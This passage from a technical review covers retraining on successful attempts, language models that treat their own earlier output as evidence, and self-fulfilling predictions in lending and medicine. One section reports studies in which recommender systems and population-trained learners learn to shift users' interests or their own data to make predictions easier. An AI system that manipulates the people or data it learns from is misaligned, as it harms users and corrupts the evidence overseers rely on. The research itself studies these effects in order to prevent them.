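| Model conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

The first round of conditioning makes the opening worse, but it corrects the later cards, so the chance of winning still rises, as Russo's result requires. Further rounds improve the opening too.

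### When retraining converges

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process leads to an optimal policy under several assumptions. The problem must have finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of steps, and each episode must end in success or failure. The starting policy must have full support, meaning it gives every action a nonzero probability in every state. The proof also assumes that each round has unlimited play and that the model fits it perfectly.

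The argument starts from the last decision. After k rounds, the probability of a final action a is proportional to

π₀(a) × p(success | a)ᵏ,

where π₀ is the starting policy. As k grows, any action with less than the highest success rate becomes vanishingly rare. Once the last decision is nearly optimal, the success rates for the decision before it reflect good play afterward, so the same argument applies there, and so on back to the first move.

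As written, the proof describes optimal play as fixed sequences of actions, which does not fit games where the best move depends on a chance event, such as an opponent's reply. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, cover random environments and rewards along the way. They prove convergence to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes takes. If none of the original card players had ever opened with a diamond, retraining would never produce that opening.

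Convergence can be slow. With Russo's two arms, each round multiplies the odds of pulling the better arm by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02. Starting from even odds, the policy needs 230 rounds to choose that arm 99% of the time.

Retraining can also fail altogether if it pools attempts at different goals. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that is told to reach one of two states, each equally often. The agent has two actions, one for each state. Each action leads to its own state with a probability that can be set to 60%, and otherwise to the other state. The best policy always takes the action for the requested state and succeeds 60% of the time.

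The training method, however, relabels every attempt with the state it reached, as if that had been the goal. Even when the agent starts with the best policy, 40% of the attempts labeled with a given state used the wrong action for reaching it. The retrained policy therefore takes the right action only 60% of the time. Its success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% and stays there however many rounds follow.

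Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, show that the method approaches the best policy in deterministic environments and, under further conditions, in nearly deterministic ones. They also note that keeping only the attempts that reached their intended goal restores convergence but discards much of the data. The card game satisfies this requirement automatically because every player has the same goal.

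### The padlock

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining with two small sequence models. In their first experiment, on self-delusion, the model had to open a padlock by flipping 15 switches one at a time until they matched a secret code. Ten digits of the code were the same in every game and five were random. The recorded experts knew the whole code, so they flipped only the switches that needed changing. A model trained on their games learned that the padlock opens once an expert has finished with the last five switches, and it predicted that the padlock would also open after its own guesses.

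The researchers measured delusion as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predicted probability that the padlock would open and the true probability. The divergence is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more. For example, a model that is certain of an event whose true probability is ¼ has a divergence of ln 4, or about 1.386.

| Model | Delusion measure | Padlocks opened |
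|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Then fine-tuned on its own games | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random play | not reported | 0.05% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the delusion without an expert to correct the model. It needed only true feedback on whether each attempt had worked and a new random code for each game so that the model's guesses carried no information about the code.

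Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy at opening padlocks by only 0.8 percentage points, though, and that gain is reported without error bars. A player who sets the ten known switches correctly and then flips each of the other five once tries 6 of the 32 possible combinations, which opens 18.75% of padlocks. Both versions of the model did slightly worse than that. To do much better, the fine-tuned model would have had to respond to failure by trying more combinations, and its accuracy gives little sign that it did.

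The model trained on random play had as many training steps in total as the fine-tuned one, so its failure shows how much the expert games contributed. The fine-tuned model used them to learn the ten fixed digits, which random play would rarely reveal.

### Tic-tac-toe

The second experiment tested predictor-policy incoherence. Douglas and colleagues trained a model with 2.68 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, then conditioned it on winning against an opponent that moved at random. In each round, they recorded 10,000 of the model's games and fine-tuned it on them. A win scored 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. They averaged the results over four repetitions. They measured incoherence as the KL divergence between the model's moves with and without conditioning on a win.

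| Model conditioned on victory | Score moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving first | Incoherence moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The model improved in both positions, although it always moved first in the games used for fine-tuning. Nearly all of the gain came in the first round. A score of 0.83 is still weak, since a perfect player never loses at tic-tac-toe and beats a random opponent almost every time.

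Incoherence fell after the first round and rose after the second, ending higher than at the start for the first player. Douglas and colleagues point out that their theorem guarantees lower incoherence only in the limit. The card game shows that even exact retraining need not reduce it steadily. For the opening card, the same measure is 0.057 for the random players, 0.059 for the conditioned model, and then 0.057 and 0.044 after one and two rounds of retraining. The tic-tac-toe figures are therefore consistent with the theory, but they do not show incoherence disappearing. The higher scores could have other causes, such as extra practice in the positions the model reaches.

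A better test of the theory compares the retrained model, playing without any condition, with the conditioned model that generated its training games. The two should play equally well. After one round of retraining, the retrained model scored 0.73 when moving first, close to the 0.71 of the model it was imitating. After two rounds it scored 0.77, below the corresponding 0.82. Retraining was therefore less complete in practice than the theorem assumes.

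Karwowski and Douglas later changed the definition of incoherence, partly to separate it from poor performance. Their version compares a policy with one derived from the original policy's future success rates. They prove that each round of exact retraining never lowers the expected return. On 140 small random problems with between 4 and 122 states, incoherence fell as return rose over four rounds, with an average correlation of −0.98. These calculations used explicit probability tables, so they had none of the approximation errors of a trained network.

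### From small games to large models

Karwowski and Douglas show that, in deterministic problems, repeated retraining is equivalent to conditioning once on a sharpened reward. In the card game, for example, three rounds of conditioning select the card sequences that random players would choose if they had to win three times in a row with the same cards. Diamond openings then outnumber heart openings by two to one, as in the table. A designer can therefore get the improvement during training, or get it in use by sampling many attempts and keeping the best.

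Language-model developers do both. Russo treats writing text as a deterministic problem, because adding a word to a text always produces the same longer text. This rules out luck of the kind in Paster and colleagues' gamble, but incoherence can still play a part. For example, a base model might avoid an ambitious approach to a problem because most people who tried it failed, even if the model could succeed with it. Douglas and colleagues suggest that incoherence may help explain why language models need careful prompting and why training them on their own output makes them more capable.

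The theorem does not establish this for large models, because it assumes that the model fits every state exactly and that play is unlimited. A large network shares its parameters across situations, so training on one can change its behavior in another. A finite sample of attempts at a hard problem may contain no success, even if the model gives the right approach a small positive probability. And when fine-tuning improves a language model, the improvement alone is not enough to tell whether the model has become more coherent or has only learned more about the task.

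Karwowski and Douglas propose starting smaller, by training a sequence model on a game such as chess, with full control over the players in its data. Researchers could then calculate the best move for a player who will play the rest of the game like those in the data, calculate the best move for one who will play it like the model, and check which move the model chooses.

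## Language models that take their own earlier output as evidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each from the text so far, including the tokens it has already written. That text therefore mixes other people's words with the model's own. If the model treats both as the same kind of evidence, it can mistake its own guess for a fact.

### How a guess becomes evidence

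People who name the author of a research paper have usually seen the paper, so a model trained on their writing can learn that such statements are mostly true, even though it has not seen the paper itself. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* describes a model that has to answer a question about a paper whose author it does not know. It guesses "Maxwell". Once that guess is in its context, the model continues as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

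The error can be large, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the model gives Maxwell a 5% chance of being the author, and people name Maxwell 90% of the time when he is the author and 0.5% of the time when he is not. If the model guesses Maxwell and then treats the name as if a person had written it, his probability rises to 0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.005), or about 90%. It should stay at 5%, because the model's guess added no information.

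Ortega and colleagues work through the general case with a four-word exchange. The user writes the first and third words, x₁ and x₃. The model wrote x₂ and now has to predict x₄. If θ stands for whatever the authors of the training text knew, the two ways of updating are

conditioning: P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) P(x₁ | θ) P(x₂ | θ, x₁) P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

intervening: P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) P(x₁ | θ) P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

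As in the box game, intervening drops only the factor for the agent's own choice, which here is the word x₂.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the error with an imagined conversation between a customer and a fast-food assistant. The customer asks what is on the menu, and the assistant answers cheeseburgers. The customer says that it is tacos, and the assistant agrees. When the customer asks again, the assistant says cheeseburgers again, and after a second correction it agrees again. The researchers attribute this to the assistant's own sentences entering its context as ordinary evidence.

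The conversation also fits a simpler explanation. When the customer repeats the question, the context contains one claim for cheeseburgers and two for tacos, so a model that weighted all three equally would be more likely to output tacos. A model that repeats whatever followed the same question last time would output cheeseburgers.

In a bandit problem, a designer can easily tell the agent's actions from its observations. In a conversation, either party can write any word, so a model has to learn to treat the same word differently depending on whether the user or the model wrote it. Chat systems mark each turn as the user's or the assistant's, but the marks help only if training teaches the model to use them this way. Example answers written by people instead teach it to treat the assistant's words as evidence, because the writers knew things that the model cannot see. As with other agents,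 the error should do little harm when the observations, here the user's messages, make the facts clear.

Researchers had observed related behavior under other names. In 2023 Muru Zhang and colleagues described how hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, can "snowball". The text after a hallucination often agrees with it, according to the summary of their finding in *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025). An older term, exposure bias, refers to the mismatch between training, when a model learns from human text, and use, when it continues its own. *Scrutinizing the foundations* (Esanu, 2024) argues that exposure bias alone does not explain self-delusion, although writers have typically treated self-delusion as a case of exposure bias. The distinction resembles the one between drift and self-delusion in robots.

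### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how a model's past mistakes affect its later work. The prompt contained a dictionary that gave each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the user supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The model only had to carry out the plan, since the user supplied every step.

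The experiment covered seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per step would take 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

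The growing length of the text or the growing number of mistakes in it could explain this decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every past answer was correct, larger models did better, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell, even in these three models. Their size let them handle the long text, but it didn't prevent past mistakes from lowering their accuracy, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

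Qwen3 models can also run in a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before they answer. In this mode their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every past answer was wrong.

Past mistakes do not explain all of the decline in long tasks. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, process a ledger of 400 records and flag any it had already seen. Its error rate in recognizing repeats was about six times as high after step 200 as before it. The rate still rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistakes of any type, although this left just five late errors on each of his two machines. Some repeats also came 150 or 300 steps after the original, which was possible only late in the task.

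### False belief or plain repetition?

In the running-sum experiment, Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The falling scores therefore reflect new mistakes and do not show that the models treated their wrong totals as correct.

Any false conclusion the models drew was about the writer. A transcript full of arithmetic errors probably comes from somebody careless, so a model that accurately predicts the writer's next answer will often give a wrong one. Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe a drift toward a personality that makes errors. On this reading, self-conditioning is a form of self-delusion in which the hidden context is the writer's reliability. But a model that only continued a pattern of wrong answers would behave in the same way, and for a system trained to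 predict text, inferring a careless writer and continuing the pattern may be the same calculation.

Serval's ledger task leaves a similar ambiguity. The model also had to number each record, and it made no numbering error in 8,000 steps on either machine. Serval then raised one number in the model's past output by 10. In all 20 runs the model counted on from the altered number and was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. It may have taken the number as authoritative, applied a rule of adding one, or continued a pattern. Serval accepts that any of these explanations would fit the result, and points out that the model's instructions were to carry the number forward.

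Repetition is the better explanation when a model becomes more likely to take an action again after seeing that it failed. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found this in six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, that were calling software tools or repairing programs. Among four candidate actions, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the model had seen the attempt and its error message. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgment that didn't indicate whether the attempt had succeeded, and found that the presence of the failed command alone accounted for 83% of the increase. The error message made the models slightly more likely to repeat a tool call and slightly less likely to repeat faulty code.

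Models also repeat themselves on questions that have no single correct answer. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked models open-ended questions collected from real users. On questions from one collection, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 49 different answers per question in 50 attempts. The average fell to eight when the context showed one of those answers five times as the model's own earlier reply.

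The best evidence for a change in belief comes from an experiment that measured confidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city. They recorded the probability it gave each option, then asked for a final answer. They showed the model its first answer in some trials and masked it in others. Some trials also included advice from a fictitious second model.

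When there was no advice, seeing its first answer gave the model no new information, but Gemma never changed an answer it could see, and its confidence was too high by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the answer was masked, its confidence was too high by 0.001. Over all trials, including those with advice, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see it and 32.5% when it could not.

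Plain copying does not explain this well. Kumaran and colleagues asked the model an easy question, which of two numbers was even, and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these wrong answers but 8.8% of its real ones, so it was still processing the question. The bias almost disappeared when the prompt credited the visible answer to another language model. The model then changed its mind in 33.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was masked.

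This last result does not quite fit the theory of Ortega and colleagues, in which a model treats its own words the same way as anyone else's. Gemma gave its own answer more weight than another model's. A likely reason is that people seldom reverse an answer a line after writing it, so a model trained on their text learns to stay consistent with the answer it has given.

### The same error from the model and from the user

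Tsui compared what a model did when the same error was placed in its own turn, which it then continued, and in the user's message, to which it replied. In the simplest example, the error was the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. The model corrected the statement when it was in the user's message, but ended its turn without correcting it when it was in its own.

He calls the difference a blind spot and defines it as

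1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's turn) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's turn).

Across 14 openly available models not using a thinking mode, the blind spot, meaning the relative drop in recovery rate when an error is in the model's own output instead of the user's message, averaged 64.5%. With a drop of that size, a model that recovers from 60% of errors in the user's message would recover from only about 21% in its own output. The errors were identical in both places, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap.

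Tsui acknowledges that the comparison does not separate the effect of the speaker from that of the position, since a model replying to a user starts a new turn, whereas one continuing its own text is in the middle of an answer. In two models, he found a direction in the internal activations that separated the two conditions. Shifting the activations toward the "user" side made these models correct themselves more often, while a random shift mostly had no such effect. This confirms that the direction influences correction, but it may still combine speaker with position.

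The blind spot measured with inserted errors also overstates how often a model could have caught its own errors. When Tsui showed models their own real errors in a user's message, they corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may not have known the right answers to the rest.

Nam and colleagues also placed wrong answers in both positions when they tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they found much smaller differences.

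| Average effect on the three models | Error or opposing view in the assistant's earlier turns | Error or opposing view from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy on coding problems | 36% | 45% |
| Fall in accuracy on spatial reasoning | 37% | 39% |
| Answers that switched sides on a controversial claim | 28% | 18% |

The coding comparison was uneven because the assistant's error appeared in five earlier turns and the user's only once. The user also introduced the wrong answer with "I think the correct answer is", which invites agreement. Still, a model that accepts a user's wrong suggestion this often has a broader problem than misreading its own words.

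None of these experiments exactly reproduces the conditions for self-delusion, because doing so would require a fact the model cannot know and a guess that carries no information about it. A tester could choose between two equally likely answers by coin toss, insert the chosen answer as the model's own statement, and ask the model for the probability of each. Any shift from 50% would be unjustified. Repeating the test but telling the model that a coin toss chose the statement would show how much of the shift depends on the model treating it as a real claim.

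### Agents and more recent models

Agents that work on long tasks save intermediate tables, partial edits and hypotheses as well as conversation. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes failures in which one of these items contains an early mistake and later steps reuse it as if it were correct, so the final result can be consistent and still wrong. An agent that writes a hypothesis in its notes and later reads it back as a finding makes an error similar to the one in the example of the invented author.

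Sinha and colleagues estimated how common such failures are by reading annotated records of failed agents. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and 33% on WebShop (online shopping) resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because the categories they searched for included inefficient plans and misjudged progress, which can have other causes.

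The effect of an agent's own history can depend on its instructions. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compares models that see their own earlier radio messages with models that see those of the real controller. With light instructions, the two did equally well. With one overly detailed set, the performance of the models that saw their own history collapsed. One answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required handoff to another facility, which it handled correctly when given the real history. The real history caused a different error. It contained winds and altimeter settings, so the models began to include such data unprompted, with made-up values.

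*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the most recent models in any of these studies, and three older ones. A simulated user revealed each task over several messages. The researchers then replayed the same messages but replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by only 0.027 over 2,973 conversations. In a smaller set, the gain was 0.069 with the single word and 0.068 when they repeated the word to match the length of the original replies, so the shorter text did not explain the gain.

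The average effect is small, but the effect is larger in some conversations. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole request at once, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements may be due to chance, since the researchers started from poor results and tried about six replacements in each conversation. On coding tasks, blanking the earlier replies made the results worse, presumably because even a faulty draft program is useful.

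Having an earlier recovery in its context may even help an agent recover again. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type, so an error in the context does not always lead to a decline. But agents that recovered once may simply have had easier tasks, so this does not prove that the earlier recovery helped.

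### Reasoning before answering

The evidence is clearest for thinking mode. It includes the stable running sums and Tsui's finding that models trained to reason at length had a small, sometimes negative, blind spot.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving the task rather than for writing a likely continuation of the text. Chat systems also delete the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons from scratch on each turn. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the Qwen3 models did not refer to their earlier answers.

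When Sinha and colleagues asked Gemma 3, an ordinary model, to think step by step, past errors still lowered its accuracy. That test is harder to interpret, because they had to write artificial reasoning to go with the artificial answers.

A model's reasoning is also text it wrote, and a mistake there can carry over into the answer. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had a model move through a grid of walls and open cells. When they inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's move followed the inserted text. In three of the failures they examined, the model moved into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked, so a bad action does not prove a false belief.

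### Training on the model's own output

Self-delusion should fade when a model trains on its own output and is corrected by an informed expert, as in counterfactual teaching, or by true feedback on the outcome, as in the padlock experiment. The feedback has to be true because retraining on unchecked model text can entrench its errors.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, if every practice question starts a new conversation, the model never has to recover from a wrong answer in an earlier turn. Nam and colleagues trained three small models on school science questions with rewards for correct answers, with and without wrong answers inserted in the context, and then tested them on other material. The table shows accuracy after three earlier turns with the same mistake.

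| Model and test | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with inserted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, graduate-level science | 3.5% | 4.0% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, graduate-level science | 17.2% | 19.2% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, graduate-level science | 17.2% | 16.2% | 17.7% |

Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so Gemma's 3.5% means it nearly always followed the inserted mistake. Its large improvement may have an uninteresting explanation. If the inserted answers in training were always wrong, a model could learn never to repeat an earlier answer, and guessing among the other three options would score 33.3%. Designers using this method should also include correct earlier answers.

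Nam and colleagues also report that the gains did not reliably carry over to live conversations in which the model had to improve on its own failed attempts. Resisting a misleading context restores an ability the model already had, but it does not help with problems the model could not solve even without that context.

Training on examples of recovery can help even when another model wrote them. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "however". The median answer contained none in several standard sets of example conversations, but 30 and 170 in two sets written by reasoning models. He fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two sets, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. The improvement appeared on mathematical tests, although over 98% of the examples were not mathematical.

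Distillation on a student model's own output, which a teacher model scores, should also reduce self-delusion. But Yang and colleagues found that it can introduce a different error if the teacher has access to an answer key.

### Editing the context

In the running-sum task, Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in its context, and shorter windows worked better. Deleting old turns is safe when each step depends only on the last total and the next number, but most tasks need information from earlier turns.

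Deleting a failed attempt and trying again can increase repetition. Of the methods Gumaan tested with small agents, it led to the most, with 2.6 times as many exact repeats. Deleting the attempt restores the context in which the model made the mistake, and a model that always picks its most probable output will make it again. Telling the model not to repeat the command didn't help either, because the instruction puts the command back in the text.

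A better method was to replace the failed command with a description of the error, which the software generated from its own error data. This removed 76% of the increase in the probability of repeating the command, and the model no longer reproduced the command exactly. Another option is to block the model from writing a command that has already failed. These results come from very small models, so the method needs separate tests on larger agents, but it is easy to try.

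Designers can also give the model the facts it needs instead of leaving it to find them in its own output. Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every message, and within 200 steps the model had miscounted in 15 of 20 runs. When he added the correct count just before each message, the model made no counting errors in any run. Neutral text of the same length did not help, and the model miscounted in 19 runs. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable, as only four of the 15 runs that received one recovered and stayed correct to the end. The correct count came from outside the model, so a real system would need a program or database to track it.

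### Checking against something outside the model

Asking a model to check its own work gives mixed results. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the previous total before each new step. Gemma 3 did better at first, but the checks filled its context and its accuracy collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors in the checks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that self-correction is unreliable when a model has only its own judgment and works better with outside checks.

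When the model knows the answer, a small prompt can be enough to make it correct its error. Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, and the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. For DeepSeek-V3, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, about the same as its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. The word adds no information about the problem, but in human writing it often comes just before a correction.

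Review in a new session may help for a similar reason, since the reviewing model receives the text as someone else's work. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this method and predicts that it will avoid the blind spot, but does not measure the blind spot directly.

Feedback can also change a model's confidence too much. When Kumaran and colleagues hid Gemma's first answer from it and gave it opposing advice, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify, given the stated accuracy of the advice. An agent should therefore get its feedback from a reliable source, such as a test that runs the program or a search that finds the document. In the case of the invented author, the model can't find the missing name by reasoning more or rereading its answer. It has to look up the paper or keep Maxwell's probability at 5%, where it was before the model wrote his name.

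## Predictions that help to make themselves true

In the box game, looking inside the box can prove a self-deluded agent wrong, but a bank that predicts loan defaults can help cause the outcome it predicts. If the bank judges an applicant risky, it charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Its records then appear to confirm the prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example and calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to forecast. Some performative predictions make themselves false instead. For example, drivers who follow a forecast of the fastest route can congest it (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026).

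Treating actions as interventions corrects self-delusion but does not remove these loops, because in them the agent's actions affect the data it learns from.

### Retraining on data the model has changed

Let D(m) be the distribution of data that results when people act on the predictions of model m. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same for every model. Perdomo and colleagues let it vary and study what happens when a designer keeps retraining:

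next model = the model with the lowest average loss on data from D(current model).

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower loss when each is tested on the data it produces itself.

Suppose a bank forecasts a default rate of f for a group of borrowers, and the true rate is 0.2 + 0.5f. A forecast of 0.8 leads to a rate of 0.6, so retraining changes the forecast to 0.6. The rate then falls to 0.5, and the next rounds give 0.45 and 0.425. The forecast settles at 0.4, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

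Retraining converges here because each change in the forecast changes the rate by only half as much. More generally, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly a change in the model shifts the data, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1, which the example meets with ε = 0.5. Without such a condition, retraining may never converge. If the outcome always happens when the forecast is below one half and never happens otherwise, the forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

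A model can be stable under retraining and still be a bad one. Suppose borrowers default at a rate of 0.9 when the bank's forecast exceeds 0.5, and at a rate of 0.1 otherwise. A bank that starts with a forecast of 0.6 retrains to 0.9 and stays there, while one that starts at 0.4 ends at 0.1. Both final forecasts match the actual default rates, and both have an average squared error of 0.09. But nine in ten borrowers default at the first bank and one in ten at the second, and neither bank can tell from its own records that the other outcome was possible.

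Minimizing the error doesn't guarantee a forecast that matches the resulting default rate either. In the earlier example, with a rate of 0.2 + 0.5f, the average squared error is 0.2 + 0.1f. The stable forecast of 0.4 has an error of 0.24. A forecast of 0 has an error of 0.20, although it is false, because one borrower in five still defaults. Its error is lower because it makes the outcome less variable.

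Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitable losses, stable and optimal models are close when the model has little effect on the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a constructed example in which the effect is stronger and retraining converges to the model with the highest performative loss. Checking predictions against new outcomes may not expose the problem. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a predictor can shape the data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

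### How learned agents create these loops

An agent can keep a false belief by avoiding the evidence against it. Suppose it knows that one arm of a bandit pays half the time, and it tries a second arm three times. The second arm pays 60% of the time, but there is a 35% chance that it pays at most once in three tries. If that happens, an agent that always pulls the arm with the higher estimate will never pull the better arm again. The interventional policy does not always prevent this, because even an agent that infers correctly from past results gets no new results from an arm it has stopped pulling.

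*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a medical example. Suppose a hospital denies ECMO, a treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the model puts stem-cell transplant patients in that group, their survival may worsen because they no longer receive ECMO. ECMO might later improve enough to help them, but the hospital's data would not show it.

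A recommender system can influence what its users like, so it can predict clicks better either by learning their tastes or by making those tastes easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive to change the data hidden if the learner would not learn to act on it, however much it trained. They tested whether changing the training method could reveal such an incentive.

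In one test, a model had to predict two random numbers, each zero on average. Predicting more than 0.5 for one number raised the current squared error by at least 0.25 but removed the randomness from the other number at the next step. Models trained in the ordinary way passed the test by keeping both predictions near zero. Another experiment added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, this often selected learners that increased their current error to make later predictions easier.

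Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic and changed how often that type of user came back. Over 20 runs, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner but also made users' interests drift faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user. Some drift was built into the simulation, so the result illustrates the effect of the training method and is not an estimate for real audiences.

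Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any change it makes benefits another learner. This brought undesirable behavior close to normal levels in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation, possibly because swapping removes the reward for changing users, but every recommendation still changes them.

Retraining a language model on text that models wrote can create a similar loop. Suppose 30% of human writers on a subject repeat a false claim, and half of the new training text comes from the previous model. If that model repeats the claim exactly as often as it learned to, the human text gradually pulls the proportion back to 30%. But suppose the model always gives its most probable answer, so it makes the claim every time if it has learned a proportion above one half, and never otherwise. The proportion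 in the next training set is then

- 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 65% if the model makes the claim;
- 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 15% if it does not.

Both proportions sustain themselves, but the higher one can do so only while model-written text makes up at least about 29% of the training set.

The claim is still false, but the text used to train and perhaps test the next model now supports it. Unlike self-conditioning, which happens within one context, this error passes from one model to the next. Rare statements can also disappear. A statement that appears on average once in 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, and a model trained only on that sample may never produce it. Researchers call this kind of loss "model collapse".

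Designers can limit both effects by labeling model-written text and keeping a large share of human text. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests a similar step for medical models, giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, but this leaves the model with less data to learn from.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

After introducing a prediction model, hospitals often check how well it still separates patients who do well from those who do badly. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can pass this check while harming patients.

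Their example is a hospital that has given radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor grows, and then treats only patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumors have a worse prognosis, so the hospital no longer treats them. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients it would have helped.

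The table shows the example with invented survival rates and two equal-sized groups. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| | Everyone treated | Only good prognoses treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumors | 60% | 60% |
| Survival with fast-growing tumors | 40% | 20% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

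The model halves survival in one group, and its AUC goes up because the two groups now differ more. In simulations with a range of treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that a harmful model's AUC could rise by more than 0.1 even when the effects were not extreme. A beneficial model's AUC can fall, because helping the patients with the worst prognosis reduces the difference between the groups. A hospital that withdrew every model with a falling AUC would therefore withdraw some that were saving lives.

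Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, is more revealing. In the example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, but only 20% of these patients now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed treatment in any way that affected outcomes. However, retraining removes this warning. A retrained model would predict 20% survival, and 20% would survive because the hospital would go on withholding radiotherapy. The new model would be well calibrated and further retraining would not change it, but it would be just as harmful.

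These results come from proofs and simulations, not patient records. The proofs assume that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the model adds a single yes-or-no feature.

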